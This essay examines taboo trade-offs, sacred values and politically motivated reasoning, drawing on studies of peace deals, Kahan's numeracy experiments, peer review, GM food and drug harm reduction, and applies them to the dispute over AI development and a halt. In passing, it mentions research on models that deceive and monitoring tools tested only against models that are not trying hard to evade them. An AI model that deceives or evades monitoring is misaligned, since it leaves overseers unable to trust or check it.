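Outrage at a taboo trade-off can fade quickly. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with one after someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. In his earlier research, for example, people softened their opposition to selling organs for transplant if he convinced them that sales would save lives, and that the poor would get help to buy organs and would not have to sell their own out of desperation.

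Psychologist Adam Waytz explains in Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* that people also object less to the same trade-off when the proposal mentions "costs and benefits" and "analysis" instead of money and the sacred thing.

The first method gives people a reason to change their minds, because anyone who opposes a market for the sake of human life should care whether it saves lives. The second changes only how the deal is described, so it gives them no new information. If a person accepts a deal under one description and rejects it under the other, at least one of her answers doesn't reflect what she values.

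Robert's dilemma shows how much can depend on what a description leaves out. The story mentioned better equipment and more talented doctors but didn't mention that they might save several children. If they would, Robert may have been choosing between lives.

Both sides of the AI dispute can present a trade-off as either routine or tragic. A company can call faster development "staying competitive", or say that it must keep a reckless rival from building superintelligence first. A campaigner for a halt can call the delay to medicines an "economic cost", or speak of patients who will die waiting. The tragic descriptions are more informative if they are true, but neither kind of description establishes how reckless the rival is or how many patients would die.

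### Easy refusals and offers that backfire

Observers approve of people who reject a taboo trade-off quickly. Hanselmann and Tanner (2008), in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, tested whether people who face such a trade-off find it easy to decide. They gave hypothetical choices to 84 students in Zurich, and to another 130 in a second experiment. In a taboo choice, the head of a flooded village had to choose between flood protection and a facelift for the village square. In a tragic choice, a chief executive could pay for either factory safety or pollution control. The routine choice was between two jobs.

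| Type of choice | Difficulty, first experiment (1–7) | Difficulty, second experiment (1–7) | Negative emotion, first experiment (1–7) | Negative emotion, second experiment (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 2.89 | 3.77 | 2.90 | 1.86 |
| Taboo | 2.34 | 3.11 | 3.28 | 2.07 |
| Tragic | 5.25 | 4.64 | 4.75 | 2.74 |

Students found the taboo choices easier than the routine ones. They also found them slightly more unpleasant, though in the second experiment that difference could easily be due to chance. Hanselmann and Tanner suggest that a sacred value works as a shortcut by giving people a single reason that is enough to decide. But nearly everyone in the first experiment strongly preferred flood protection to a prettier square, so the choice would have been easy even if they had weighed every consideration.

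If people weigh costs and benefits, a better offer should at least make refusal harder. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* with 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All of them opposed the proposed compromises. The researchers separated those who would refuse however great the benefit to their people, including 46% of the settlers and 54% of the students, from those whose opposition was strong but not absolute.

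Each person then reacted to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment, the basic version required Israel to give up 99% of the West Bank. The second added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. In the third, Palestinians would in exchange give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

The offer of money made ordinary opponents less hostile to the deal, but it increased anger and support for violent opposition among those who refused absolutely. In another experiment with settlers, the promise of a life free from war and terrorism had the same effect. *Reframing sacred values*, an essay on negotiation, explains that people take such offers as an insult.

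A sacrifice by the other side had the opposite effect. Among settlers who refused absolutely, it cut the odds of intense support for violence to about a quarter. Ginges and colleagues found no sign that it made people more confident the deal would work, so the settlers were probably responding to the gesture itself.

Later studies mostly agree. In *Emerging sacred values* (2009), Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues asked 75 Iranians about deals to end their country's nuclear programme. Those who would not give it up under any circumstances were angrier when the deal included $40 billion. The programme was fairly new, which suggests that an issue doesn't need centuries of religious history to become sacred. In *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (2010), Dehghani, Atran and colleagues report a survey of 1,997 Iranians that found the backfire effect in a small part of the population.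 Both rewards and threats of punishment produced it. But it appeared for nuclear energy and not for nuclear weapons, so even a closely related issue may not provoke the same reaction.

Sheikh, Ginges and Atran also write in *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict* that material offers often backfire. But the same few researchers took part in nearly all of this work, so a replication by an unconnected team would be more useful than another study from them.

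### Months of lead and access to models

Suppose Ana, who works on safety at an AI company, asks at a conference how many months of lead over a less careful rival would justify more capability work (research that makes models more powerful). Ben, who campaigns for a slowdown, replies that no number would.

This could be an ordinary disagreement. Ben may think the rival would copy the new methods within weeks, so the lead would vanish and the danger would remain. Ana can answer with evidence about how long earlier leads lasted. If she convinces him that this one would last two years and that her company would spend the time on alignment, he may name a number. Or he may agree with her about every date and still refuse, because he thinks nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives.

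If Ben is outraged, he also judges Ana. He says only someone the company had bought could ask such a question. He wants the organisers to drop her from next year's programme and condemns those who won't. That evening he signs up for a protest. None of this helps anyone estimate how long a lead would last, and it gives other people in the room who have estimates a reason to keep quiet.

Some suspicion of Ana might be fair. If she has a say in whether the company goes ahead, her question is evidence of what she would be willing to do. But she may have asked it to show that no achievable lead would be long enough, and Ben won't find out unless he lets her finish. They may also disagree about what kind of trade-off it is. Ana believes a careless winner could kill everyone, so she sees a tragic choice, with lives on both sides, while Ben hears an offer to exchange lives for market share.

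Now suppose Ben puts the question to Carl, who studies deception in the newest models and believes that no one should ever abandon safety research. He asks how long a verified halt would have to last before Carl would give up all access to advanced models. Carl might reply that a two-year halt would stop most of his research, because weaker models don't deceive in the ways he needs to study, and would give him little in return. He might add that he would accept a ten-year halt, because theorists could make real progress in that time.

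Carl is outraged and says that Ben wants safety research to fail so that the campaign can continue. He urges his colleagues to stop inviting campaigners to their seminars, and he volunteers for another project on the newest model. He hasn't said how much of his work depends on that model, which is what Ben needed to know. If he would have said half last week and now decides that all of it does, without having learned anything new about his experiments, his judgement is distorted.

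Ben could try to win Carl over with a well-paid fellowship for the length of the halt. If Carl's commitment is absolute, the results from the West Bank and Gaza suggest that the money would make him angrier. Ben might do better to say publicly that safety work inside an AI company can be honourable, especially if his own group treats it as unforgivable.

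## How group loyalty affects the reading of evidence

Ben could lose his friends if he accepted a sound safety result from an AI company, and Carl could lose the goodwill of his colleagues if he endorsed a good plan for verifying a halt. A person in this position may read evidence in the way that protects his standing in a group he values, which Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, calls identity-protective cognition. He can do this without lying, and he may not notice that he is doing it.

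### What a wrong belief costs

Kahan, Peters and colleagues point out in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017) that being wrong about climate change does an individual citizen almost no harm, because her vote and her purchases have too little effect to change the climate. But if she takes the view that her friends associate with the other side, she may lose their trust, and perhaps work as well. As an individual, she is better off believing what her group believes. When millions of people do the same, the public can't agree on facts that everyone needs.

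Few facts become tests of group loyalty. Americans don't split by party over whether antibiotics work against bacterial infections, and Kahan and colleagues expect people to judge such questions sensibly. Problems arise when an answer comes to signal group membership. In AI safety, saying that alignment will take decades might signal membership, but a view on the best way to find a bug in a training run presumably doesn't.

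The theory of identity-protective cognition fits AI safety communities only in part. A researcher whose employer, friends and funders all belong to one small network has more to lose by changing sides than a voter does. But if she helps decide whether a model is safe to release, a mistake could do great harm, so she has a reason to get the answer right that the voter lacks. Identity-protective cognition should therefore be more common among people who argue about alignment online than among the few who help make such decisions.

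### The skin cream and the gun ban

Kahan's theory predicts that people who are good with numbers will disagree more about facts, because they are better equipped to find support for whatever their group believes. A rival explanation, that people disagree about facts because they understand science poorly, predicts that people who are good with numbers will disagree less.

To test the two explanations, Kahan and colleagues measured the numeracy (skill in reasoning with numbers) of 1,111 American adults in 2013. They then asked each person to interpret the results of an invented study. Some people read about a trial of a new cream for skin rashes, with results like these:

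| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

People who used the cream did worse than people who didn't. Of the 298 users, 75% got better, compared with 84% of the 128 non-users. The cream seems to work at first glance because far more users got better than got worse, and because more people got better with it than without it, but the two groups differ in size.

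Other participants were told that the same four numbers showed the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public, counting cities where crime had fallen or risen. In both versions, the researchers swapped the column headings for some people, so that the correct answer was sometimes that the cream or the ban helped and sometimes that it did harm.

Of all participants, 59% got the problem wrong. On the skin cream version, liberals and conservatives did about equally well, and more numerate people did better. Among participants in roughly the top tenth for numeracy, 75% answered the skin cream version correctly, but only 57% answered the gun ban version correctly.

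Kahan and colleagues found that people were more likely to read the table correctly when the correct answer favoured their political side than when it went against it. The gap was 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy scores (three right answers) and 45 points among people with high scores (seven right answers).

Kahan and colleagues think numerate people used their skill selectively, accepting the tempting wrong answer if it suited their politics and otherwise working until they noticed that the groups differed in size. They estimate that high numeracy raised a conservative's chance of a correct answer by 21 percentage points when the data showed that the ban increased crime, but by only 3 points when the data showed that it reduced crime. For liberals, the gain was 32 points when the data showed a reduction in crime and 11 points when the data showed an increase.

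This would be a problem for communities that pride themselves on careful reasoning about probabilities, because their most skilled members could be the most partial. However, the estimate is imprecise. The partisan gap was 20 points larger among the highly numerate, with a margin of error of 16 points.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Most other researchers have not found that numeracy makes partisan bias worse. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that people read data in ways that suited their politics, but that more numerate people were not especially prone to this. In emails that appear in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan argued that it was misleading to call this a failed replication, because the study differed from his in its size and in how widely its participants varied in numeracy and politics. His complaint was reasonable,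 since a small study can easily miss a difference in partisan bias between more and less numerate people.

Larger studies followed. According to Yu and Opfer, who later ran their own replication, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) tested 3,000 people and found no general tendency for numeracy to increase the effect of ideology. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) asked 746 Western Europeans about immigration and did not find more polarization among the highly numerate. The best-known successful replication is an Australian study, *I'll See It When I Believe It* (Nurse and Grant, 2019), which tested the effect using the topic of climate change risks.

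In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) count that study as the only independent success, against six failures and three mixed results. To meet Kahan's objection, they then tested 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel that one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable. Each person read a table that applied the original numbers to one of five issues, such as gun control, health care or taxes.

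People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. Numerate people did better than others, and their advantage was practically the same whether or not the correct answer suited their politics. On gun control, the more numerate half showed a smaller partisan gap (2 points) than the less numerate half (19 points), though this difference could be due to chance.

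On some heated topics, even the basic partisan gap does not appear. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 Democrats and Republicans interpreted similar tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine, and the two parties did about equally well on all four topics. An issue can therefore divide people bitterly without making them misread a table about it, which is a reason not to assume that people in the AI dispute misread their evidence.

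### Loyalty or prior belief

The 9-point gap may not all come from loyalty. A liberal usually belongs to a group that favours gun control and also believes, perhaps after reading about it, that gun control works. When an experimenter changes the table so that it goes against the group's position, she also makes it contradict what liberals already believed. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the most common experiments therefore can't separate group loyalty from prior belief.

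Prior beliefs can affect reasoning even when no group is involved. If a restaurant bill is twice what you expected, you add it up again, but if it is about what you expected, you just pay it. So you miss more of the mistakes that match your expectations. People who saw the answer they expected in Kahan's table may likewise have had no reason to look again. They still misread the table, because they were asked what its numbers showed, not whether gun bans work.

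The same problem affects experiments in which researchers attribute identical information to different political parties. People may follow their own party out of loyalty, or because they think it is usually right. Suppose a campaigner for a slowdown trusts a safety result less when it comes from an AI company than when it comes from a university. She may be loyal to her own side, or she may reasonably think that companies are poor judges of their own products.

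Researchers can partly separate the influence of political identity from that of prior beliefs by asking people beforehand what they believe about the issue. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand did this in the three studies in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021). Political identity still affected how people read the evidence after the researchers allowed for prior beliefs. This effect was no stronger among skilled reasoners, but their prior beliefs affected their reading more strongly. When Stagnaro and colleagues made the same adjustment in their larger study, the effect of political identity fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Agreement with prior beliefs had a separate effect of about 6 points.

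Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, found that among 1,000 American adults, numeracy increased bias when they classified people by what they already believed about the question, but not when they classified them by politics. The increase appeared for questions about skin cream as well as guns. No political party has a position on skin cream, so group loyalty can't explain that result. But Yu and Opfer hadn't planned this analysis, and their participants answered correctly only about half the time, no better than chance, so I would not put much weight on it alone.

 

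The adjustment for prior beliefs is rough. One survey question measures a belief imperfectly, so some of the belief's influence may look like the influence of party. But people may have picked up the belief from their group, in which case the adjustment hides part of the group's influence. The best current estimate is that political identity shifts how people read a table by about 8 points, and that skill with numbers neither increases nor removes the shift.

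### Scientists judging rival work

Most people in Kahan's experiments were not experts on guns or crime. The AI dispute often involves specialists who judge each other's research, so studies of scientists are a closer comparison. These studies also show how biased people can be when they have no moral disagreement.

In *Publication Prejudices* (1977), psychologist Michael Mahoney describes sending a manuscript to 75 reviewers for a journal of behaviour analysis, a school of psychology that relies heavily on rewards. The manuscript reported an experiment on whether rewarding an activity makes people less interested in it later. Every copy described the same procedure, but Mahoney varied the results. Reviewers rated the methods an average of 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 6 when the results favoured the behaviourist view, and 2.4 when the results went the other way. Their ratings of whether the paper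 deserved publication were 3.2 and 1.8.

About 71% of the reviewers who disliked the results noticed an accidental inconsistency in the manuscript, compared with 25% of those who liked the results. Kahan thinks something similar happened with the gun ban, in that people looked for mistakes mainly when they wanted to find them.

Mahoney's gaps are large, but he divided the 75 reviewers among five versions, so each average comes from only about 15 people. He also inferred their views from the journal they worked for. Reviewers of the same version agreed poorly, which suggests that much besides the results affected their ratings.

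A larger experiment, *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review* (Emerson, Warme and colleagues, 2010), found a smaller effect. More than 200 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals each received one of two versions of an invented paper. In one version a treatment worked better than the alternative, and in the other there was no difference. Reviewers recommended publication 97% of the time for the first version and 80% for the second. They rated the methods 8.2 out of 10 in the first and 7.5 in the second, although the methods were identical. These reviewers had no obvious camp to defend, so a preference for interesting results can produce some of the partiality we might otherwise blame on loyalty.

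Jonathan Koehler tested how prior beliefs affect judgments of research in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993). He gave advanced science students background information that led them to form beliefs about fictional issues, then asked them to judge research reports. The students rated reports that agreed with their new beliefs as better research, especially if those beliefs were strong. They had no careers or friendships at stake, so this is good evidence that prior beliefs can have this effect without group loyalty.

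Koehler then surveyed parapsychologists, who study claims such as telepathy, and sceptics who reject such claims. They too preferred studies that agreed with their views. In both experiments, the effect was larger for general judgements, such as the overall quality of the methods, than for specific questions, such as whether the researchers had assigned people to groups at random. AI researchers who disagree about whether a paper is "rigorous" may therefore find it more useful to ask each other about particular steps.

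Koehler also argues that this preference can be reasonable. A surprising result is some evidence that a study went wrong. For example, in 2011, physicists in Italy reported that particles called neutrinos had travelled faster than light. Most other physicists suspected faulty equipment, because a great deal of evidence indicated that nothing can travel that fast, and the team later found a loose cable.

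But someone who reasons this way can count the same doubt twice. Suppose a safety researcher thinks a treaty would be impossible to verify, and a new study finds that inspectors could detect secret training runs. She may fairly doubt the finding because of what she already knows. But if she also rates the study's methods as worse because she doubts the finding, and then cites those methods as a further reason to doubt it, she has used her original opinion twice. A campaigner who thinks alignment is hopeless can make the same mistake with a promising interpretability paper.

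### Researchers who test their own treatments

Psychotherapy research offers more evidence, because many of the people who compare two therapies already believe in one of them. They may have invented it, trained in it or written its manual. Psychologists call this belief researcher allegiance, and they can check whether it predicts which therapy performs better.

Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues (1999), in *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances*, examined 29 comparisons of therapies. They measured allegiance from the researchers' writings, self-ratings and ratings by colleagues. Together, the three measures correlated at 0.85 with the results, so they could account for about 72% of the variation in which therapy did better. Later work suggests that 72% is far too high as a general estimate.

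*Researcher Allegiance in Psychotherapy Outcome Research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies). The average correlation between researchers' allegiance to a therapy and study results was 0.26, equivalent to a standardized difference of about 0.54, which psychologists usually call medium-sized. Allegiance would account for about 7% of the variation in results.

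The correlation doesn't prove bias, because researchers may come to favour a therapy after seeing it work. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues addressed this in *Is the Allegiance Effect an Epiphenomenon of True Efficacy Differences Between Treatments?* (2012), a meta-analysis of treatments for trauma. Allegiance still predicted the results after they accounted for real differences between the treatments. That makes bias more likely, though it doesn't show how bias would have affected the results.

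The effect may also fade. *Researcher Allegiance and Meta-Analysis* (Gaffan, Tsaousis and Kemp-Wheeler, 1995) found that allegiance could predict about half of the advantage of cognitive therapy over other treatments for depression in an older set of studies, but found no such link in a newer set. Perhaps researchers had learned to make fairer comparisons, or fewer of them were still trying to prove that a new therapy worked.

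Unlike Mahoney's reviewers, these researchers produced the evidence as well as judging it. Someone who believes in one therapy may hire better therapists to deliver it, or compare it with a weak version of a rival therapy, and then report the results honestly. An AI company could similarly test its own method for monitoring models only against models that aren't trying hard to evade it. A campaign group could test a plan for treaty inspections against a cheat who is unrealistically easy to catch. Reading the final paper more carefully would not correct either mistake.

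Researchers who study motivated numeracy have allegiances of their own. Kahan defended an effect he had helped to discover, and two of the three researchers who reported failing to find the effect in 2023 had already criticized it. Stagnaro and colleagues registered their plan before collecting data and consulted one of the original researchers, which left them less room to favour their own view.

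These disputes all involve some moral feeling, since therapists care about their patients and sceptics may despise what they see as fraud. But nobody in them thought the other side was risking human extinction. Scientists in the disputes over rewards and psychotherapy still rate papers from their own camp somewhat more highly, so if safety researchers do the same, that alone doesn't show that sacred values are to blame.

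### What skill and training can do

Good reasoning seems to help, contrary to the fear that Kahan's experiment raised. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) asked Americans how likely each of 16 political statements was to be true. After each answer, participants saw the word "true" or "false", a hint they knew was right two-thirds of the time. Later they judged the statements again.

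The researchers compared each person's new answer with the one that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, would give from their starting belief. People who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the formula and showed little sign of favouring their own party more than lower scorers did. This design avoids treating people as biased merely because they started with different beliefs. But a hint of known reliability is much simpler than an alignment paper, whose reliability is often in dispute.

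*Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) reports two large experiments on how far people follow their party's position on a policy. Information about the policy weakened the party's influence, but effortful thinking alone did not. Someone who hears only that "the safety community" opposes a treaty may therefore gain more from reading the treaty's inspection clauses than from an hour of reflection.

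Clearer presentation also improves accuracy. When Yu and Opfer showed people the cream or gun data as shaded lines of equal length, which made the proportions easy to compare, 56% answered correctly, compared with 43% of those who saw a table. The lines helped about as much with skin cream as with guns, so they made the problem easier without removing any bias specific to politics. By contrast, in a conference poster titled *Motivated Numeracy*, Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023) report that ideological bias dropped significantly once people saw a simplified version of the problem.

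Training may do little about the social penalties for changing one's mind. Kahan and colleagues accept that some people have a disposition that guards them against identity-protective cognition, but they think it is rare and distinct from numeracy or scientific knowledge. They would rather prevent facts from becoming signs of group membership. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) reports that partisans respond less to evidence in hostile settings, so the tone of an argument may matter too.

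Mahoney's experiment suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on reviewers being impartial. If his reviewers had judged the methods before seeing the results, they could not have marked down the methods for producing unwelcome results. Some journals now decide whether to publish a study before the researchers collect any data. AI researchers planning a test of a monitoring tool or a treaty inspection could likewise ask people from both camps to approve the design before anyone knows the result.

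## Comparable disputes over climate, modified crops and drugs

The argument over AI resembles some older disputes in which one side wants to restrict something and the other offers a technical or partial remedy. Many environmentalists want deep cuts in carbon emissions, while some engineers propose to cool the planet artificially. Opponents of genetically modified crops want to ban them, while supporters see them as a way to prevent malnutrition. Some governments punish drug use, while many doctors would rather make it less deadly. Psychologists have studied how people in these disputes judge evidence and whether different facts would change their minds.

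### Climate change and unwelcome remedies

People sometimes doubt that a problem is real because they dislike the remedy usually proposed for it. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this idea in four studies. In one, Republicans and Democrats read a forecast that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, along with a policy response. Only 22% of Republicans accepted the forecast when the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, but 55% did when it relied on the free market, for instance through new green technology (Duke University, *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently*, 2014). Democrats' answers didn't depend on the policy.

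In a study about crime, supporters of gun control similarly played down the frequency of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

A carbon tax is not evidence of how fast the planet is warming, so the gap of 33 percentage points looks like a distortion. A Republican could reply that people who want a new tax have a motive to exaggerate the warming. That would justify some extra doubt, but probably not a gap this large.

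Both sides of the AI dispute agree that there is a danger, so solution aversion would have to affect a narrower question, such as how hard alignment is. A researcher who would hate a halt to AI development has a motive to think alignment is manageable, and a campaigner who despises the AI companies has a motive to think it is hopeless.

If people doubt the evidence for a problem because they dislike the proposed remedy, they might accept that evidence when offered a remedy they like. *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, by Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, tested this idea with about 3,000 American and English adults. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the planet to offset warming, for example by spraying clouds to make them reflect more sunlight. The researchers expected it to appeal to people they call hierarchical individualists, who value commerce and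 established authority and tend to doubt climate risks. Egalitarian communitarians, who are more suspicious of commerce, tend to take those risks seriously.

Each person first read one of three news stories. In one, scientists called for stricter limits on carbon emissions. In another, they called for investment in geoengineering as a more effective alternative to stricter limits. The third was about who should pay for traffic lights near new buildings. Everyone then judged the same scientific article, which reported that carbon dioxide would stay in the air longer than previously estimated.

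The two groups disagreed less about the article after the geoengineering story than after the one about emission limits. Hierarchical individualists found the article about a fifth of a standard deviation more credible, and egalitarian communitarians found it less credible by about the same amount. So people who worry about the climate also trusted climate science less when it was paired with a remedy they disliked.

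However, the geoengineering story didn't reduce disagreement compared with the story about traffic lights. Among Americans, the story about emission limits increased disagreement. That story also came with pictures of smokestacks and a protest banner, so the pictures may have annoyed people as much as the policy did. The gap between the two groups' views of climate risk itself, as opposed to the article, hardly changed.

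Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objects that the news story about geoengineering didn't match mainstream scientific opinion. The story presented geoengineering as an alternative to emission limits, whereas the abstract calls it a supplement. People who dislike emission limits may have welcomed the story because it seemed to offer a way to avoid them, in which case an accurate story might have had less effect.

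### The fear that a remedy will weaken restraint

Some people oppose even research into geoengineering because they fear that hope of a technical solution will weaken efforts to cut emissions. This would be a case of moral hazard, in which people take less care because something protects them from the consequences. The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, reports that resistance based on this argument delayed a very simple experiment by Cambridge scientists with a hose attached to a helium balloon.

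Kahan and colleagues found no sign of moral hazard in their experiment. People who read about geoengineering were slightly more concerned about climate change (by about an eighth of a standard deviation) than those who read about traffic lights. But the researchers measured concern, and someone can worry more about the climate while becoming less willing to pay for emission cuts. An experiment using a single news story also can't show what an oil company would do if it could cite a large geoengineering programme as a reason to keep drilling.

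Advocates of an AI slowdown can likewise fear that companies will use technical safety work as an excuse to carry on. The experiment gives some reason to think that hearing about such work won't make the public complacent. But it offers little evidence about the companies, which decide whether to train the next model.

### Modified crops and "no matter what"

Scientists engineered golden rice to provide vitamin A, because a lack of it can cause blindness. Campaigners have fought its introduction in Africa and Asia. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, suspected that no benefit would be large enough to persuade many of these opponents. This would be consequence insensitivity, which means keeping a moral position even if its expected good or bad effects did not occur.

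Their 2013 survey used questions that Baron and Spranca developed to measure protected values. Of the 803 Americans who gave consistent answers, 64% opposed the genetic engineering of plants and animals. Among these opponents, 71% agreed that it "should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". This 71% also reported more disgust at the thought of someone eating modified food (5.5 on a nine-point scale) than other opponents (4.4) or supporters (2.6).

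In a separate pilot study, some people read ten arguments for modified food before they answered questions about absolute opposition, and others read them afterwards. Absolute opposition was 29% in the first group and 35% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Scott and colleagues took this as a sign that even strong arguments don't persuade absolute opponents. But with only about 340 people, the study could have missed a modest effect.

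Critics doubted that people meant their answers literally. Gray and Schein (2016) reanalysed the survey in *No Absolutism Here* and found that among the supposed absolutists, beliefs about harm explained 30 times as much of the variation in moral judgement as disgust did. This suggests that these people did care about consequences.

A blog post, *No, psychologists haven’t shown that GMO opponents don’t care about evidence* (2016), also objects that the survey's idea of an absolute value combines several properties that ethicists keep apart. Scott and colleagues describe such values as unconditional, needing no further justification and protected from trade-offs with money. These properties needn't go together. For example, a doctor may follow an unconditional rule against affairs with patients and still have excellent reasons for it.

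Royzman and colleagues made the most direct challenge in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?*, which reports five new studies. They found that most of the apparent absolutists had misunderstood the key question or couldn't answer it validly. When they clarified the question and excluded people who couldn't give a valid answer, absolute opposition fell almost to zero. When they helped opponents imagine a world where modified food was safe and useful, most were willing to welcome it there.

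This is strong evidence that the original figure of 71% was far too high. "Almost zero" may be too low, though, because screening can also remove people who should be counted. Someone who insists that modified food could never be safe may have misunderstood a hypothetical question, or refused to consider it because her mind is made up.

The original researchers have kept to their view. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) surveyed 1,599 people and classed 81% of American opponents, 87% of German ones and 93% of French ones as insensitive to consequences. These people were also more willing to take part in activism than other opponents, so confusion alone can't explain their answers. But people who say "no matter what" just to mean that they feel very strongly would also be more willing to take part.

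Surveys that put such questions only to opponents can make one side look uniquely stubborn. Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023), in *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, therefore questioned both sides in a survey of 636 Germans. Opponents saw three absolutist statements against modified crops, and supporters saw three matching statements in favour. One of the supporters' statements was that the crops should be allowed however great the risks and however small the benefits. The table shows the average number of statements, out of three, that people accepted.

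| Strength of view | Opponents | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1.97 (203 people) | 1.44 (103 people) |
| Medium | 2.39 (131 people) | 1.37 (35 people) |
| Strong | 2.65 (150 people) | 1.43 (14 people) |

Opponents were more absolute than supporters at every strength of view, so how much people cared doesn't fully explain the difference. Yet even moderate supporters accepted nearly half of the statements on their side. Presumably few people who only lean towards modified crops would want them on sale if they were poisonous, which is another reason to doubt that such answers are literal.

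Most opponents also accepted a trade-off in a different setting. Among opponents, 67% thought it acceptable to divert a runaway train so that it killed one worker instead of five, compared with 79% of supporters.

Even if opponents care about consequences, they may misjudge them. In a 2015 poll that Scott and colleagues cite, 88% of members of a large American scientific society thought modified food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. As with Baron's cloning experiment, we can't tell from the correlation between dislike and belief in danger which came first.

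Absolute language about AI calls for the same caution. A campaigner who says that nobody should build superintelligence "no matter what" may mean only that she can't imagine adequate safeguards. Even the *Statement on Superintelligence* includes conditions for ending its ban. A researcher who says that safety work must never stop may be assuming that any halt would be short or that rivals would cheat. In both cases, it would help to ask again about a world without the problem they have in mind.

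### Drugs and the choice between less harm and less use

Harm reduction means making an activity less dangerous without trying to make it less common. The standard example is giving clean needles to people who inject drugs, and another is giving them supervised rooms to inject in. *Moral foundations underpinning attitudes toward supervised consumption services across Canada’s prairie provinces* (Pijl, Golding and colleagues, 2025) describes the evidence that such rooms keep people safe as indisputable, yet Canadians remain divided over them.

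Moral feeling seems to be part of the reason. *Moral Outrage and Opposition to Harm Reduction* (MacCoun, 2012) reports telephone surveys of Californian adults about risks such as heroin, tobacco, teenage sex and skateboarding. People who expressed more moral outrage at an activity were more likely to prefer reducing the number of people who did it over reducing the harm it caused. Disgust was the best predictor of this preference. But MacCoun counted calling an activity "dangerous" as a sign of outrage, so the measure mixes moral feeling with beliefs about harm.

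Wylie, Sharma and Gantman found a similar pattern in four studies with 1,090 people. The more strongly people objected to risky sex, gun ownership or smoking, the less they supported drugs that prevent HIV, gun safety training or e-cigarettes. The studies didn't cover illegal drugs, and the results are correlations. Researchers who surveyed more than 1,000 Americans add in Scientific American that some people object to an activity because of the harm it does, and may find it more acceptable if it is made safer.

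*French People's positions on supervised injection facilities for drug users* reports a 2009 Ontario survey in which 31% of 968 participants agreed that injection rooms should be available to encourage safer injection. Support rose to 48% if the rooms could be shown to reduce overdose deaths or disease, and to 56% if they could be shown to reduce problems in the neighbourhood. Many participants were therefore open to evidence, although benefits to the neighbourhood persuaded more of them than benefits to drug users' health.

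That order makes sense if, as *Harm Reduction and Moral Desert in the Context of Drug Policy* suggests, some people think drug users don't deserve protection from the results of their choices. You may find that view cruel, but it is a moral view, and someone who holds it can still estimate the number of deaths accurately. They make a factual mistake only if they also deny that the rooms save lives.

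Partial improvements may also get too little credit because of what people compare them with. A forum post, *psychology research identifying a bias against harm*, describes seven experiments by Geiser, Silver and Small with 6,075 Americans. People who started from a mild wrong readily condemned a worse one more strongly, but those who started from the worse wrong distinguished less between the two. If this applies to AI, a campaigner who starts by thinking about human extinction may see little difference between a careless company and a fairly careful one. A safety researcher who starts by thinking about an unlimited race might likewise see little value in a treaty that only slows it.

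Opposition to harm reduction can also rest on a prediction. Suppose that 1,000 people in a city inject heroin and 2% of them, or 20, die each year. A programme that halves the risk would cut deaths to 10 if the number of users stayed the same. If the programme made heroin seem safer and 500 more people took it up, 15 would die, still fewer than before. Deaths would rise only if the number of users more than doubled. Someone who opposes the programme because he expects such an increase is weighing outcomes, and health officials can test his prediction by counting users and deaths.

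### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nearly all of these results come from members of the public, many of whom had probably thought little about the subject. In another 2013 survey that Scott and colleagues cite, 54% of Americans said they knew very little or nothing about biotechnology. People who have argued about AI risk for years should be less likely to misread a question about it and better able to say which facts would change their minds. They also have more to lose by changing sides. The studies of journal reviewers and therapy researchers involved specialists, but not a moral dispute as serious as this one. A survey that put Royzman's clarified questions to both AI camps would be more informative than either kind of study.

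The remedies also differ, because some technical work on AI safety makes AI more capable or more profitable, whereas clean needles don't make heroin stronger. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it easier to control but also a better product, which brings in money for the next model. The arithmetic of the heroin example still applies, but nobody can count the catastrophes that a safety technique has prevented or brought closer. An advocate of a slowdown can therefore reject some technical work because she expects it to do more harm than good, so her refusal is weaker evidence of bias than a refusal to fund clean needles would be.

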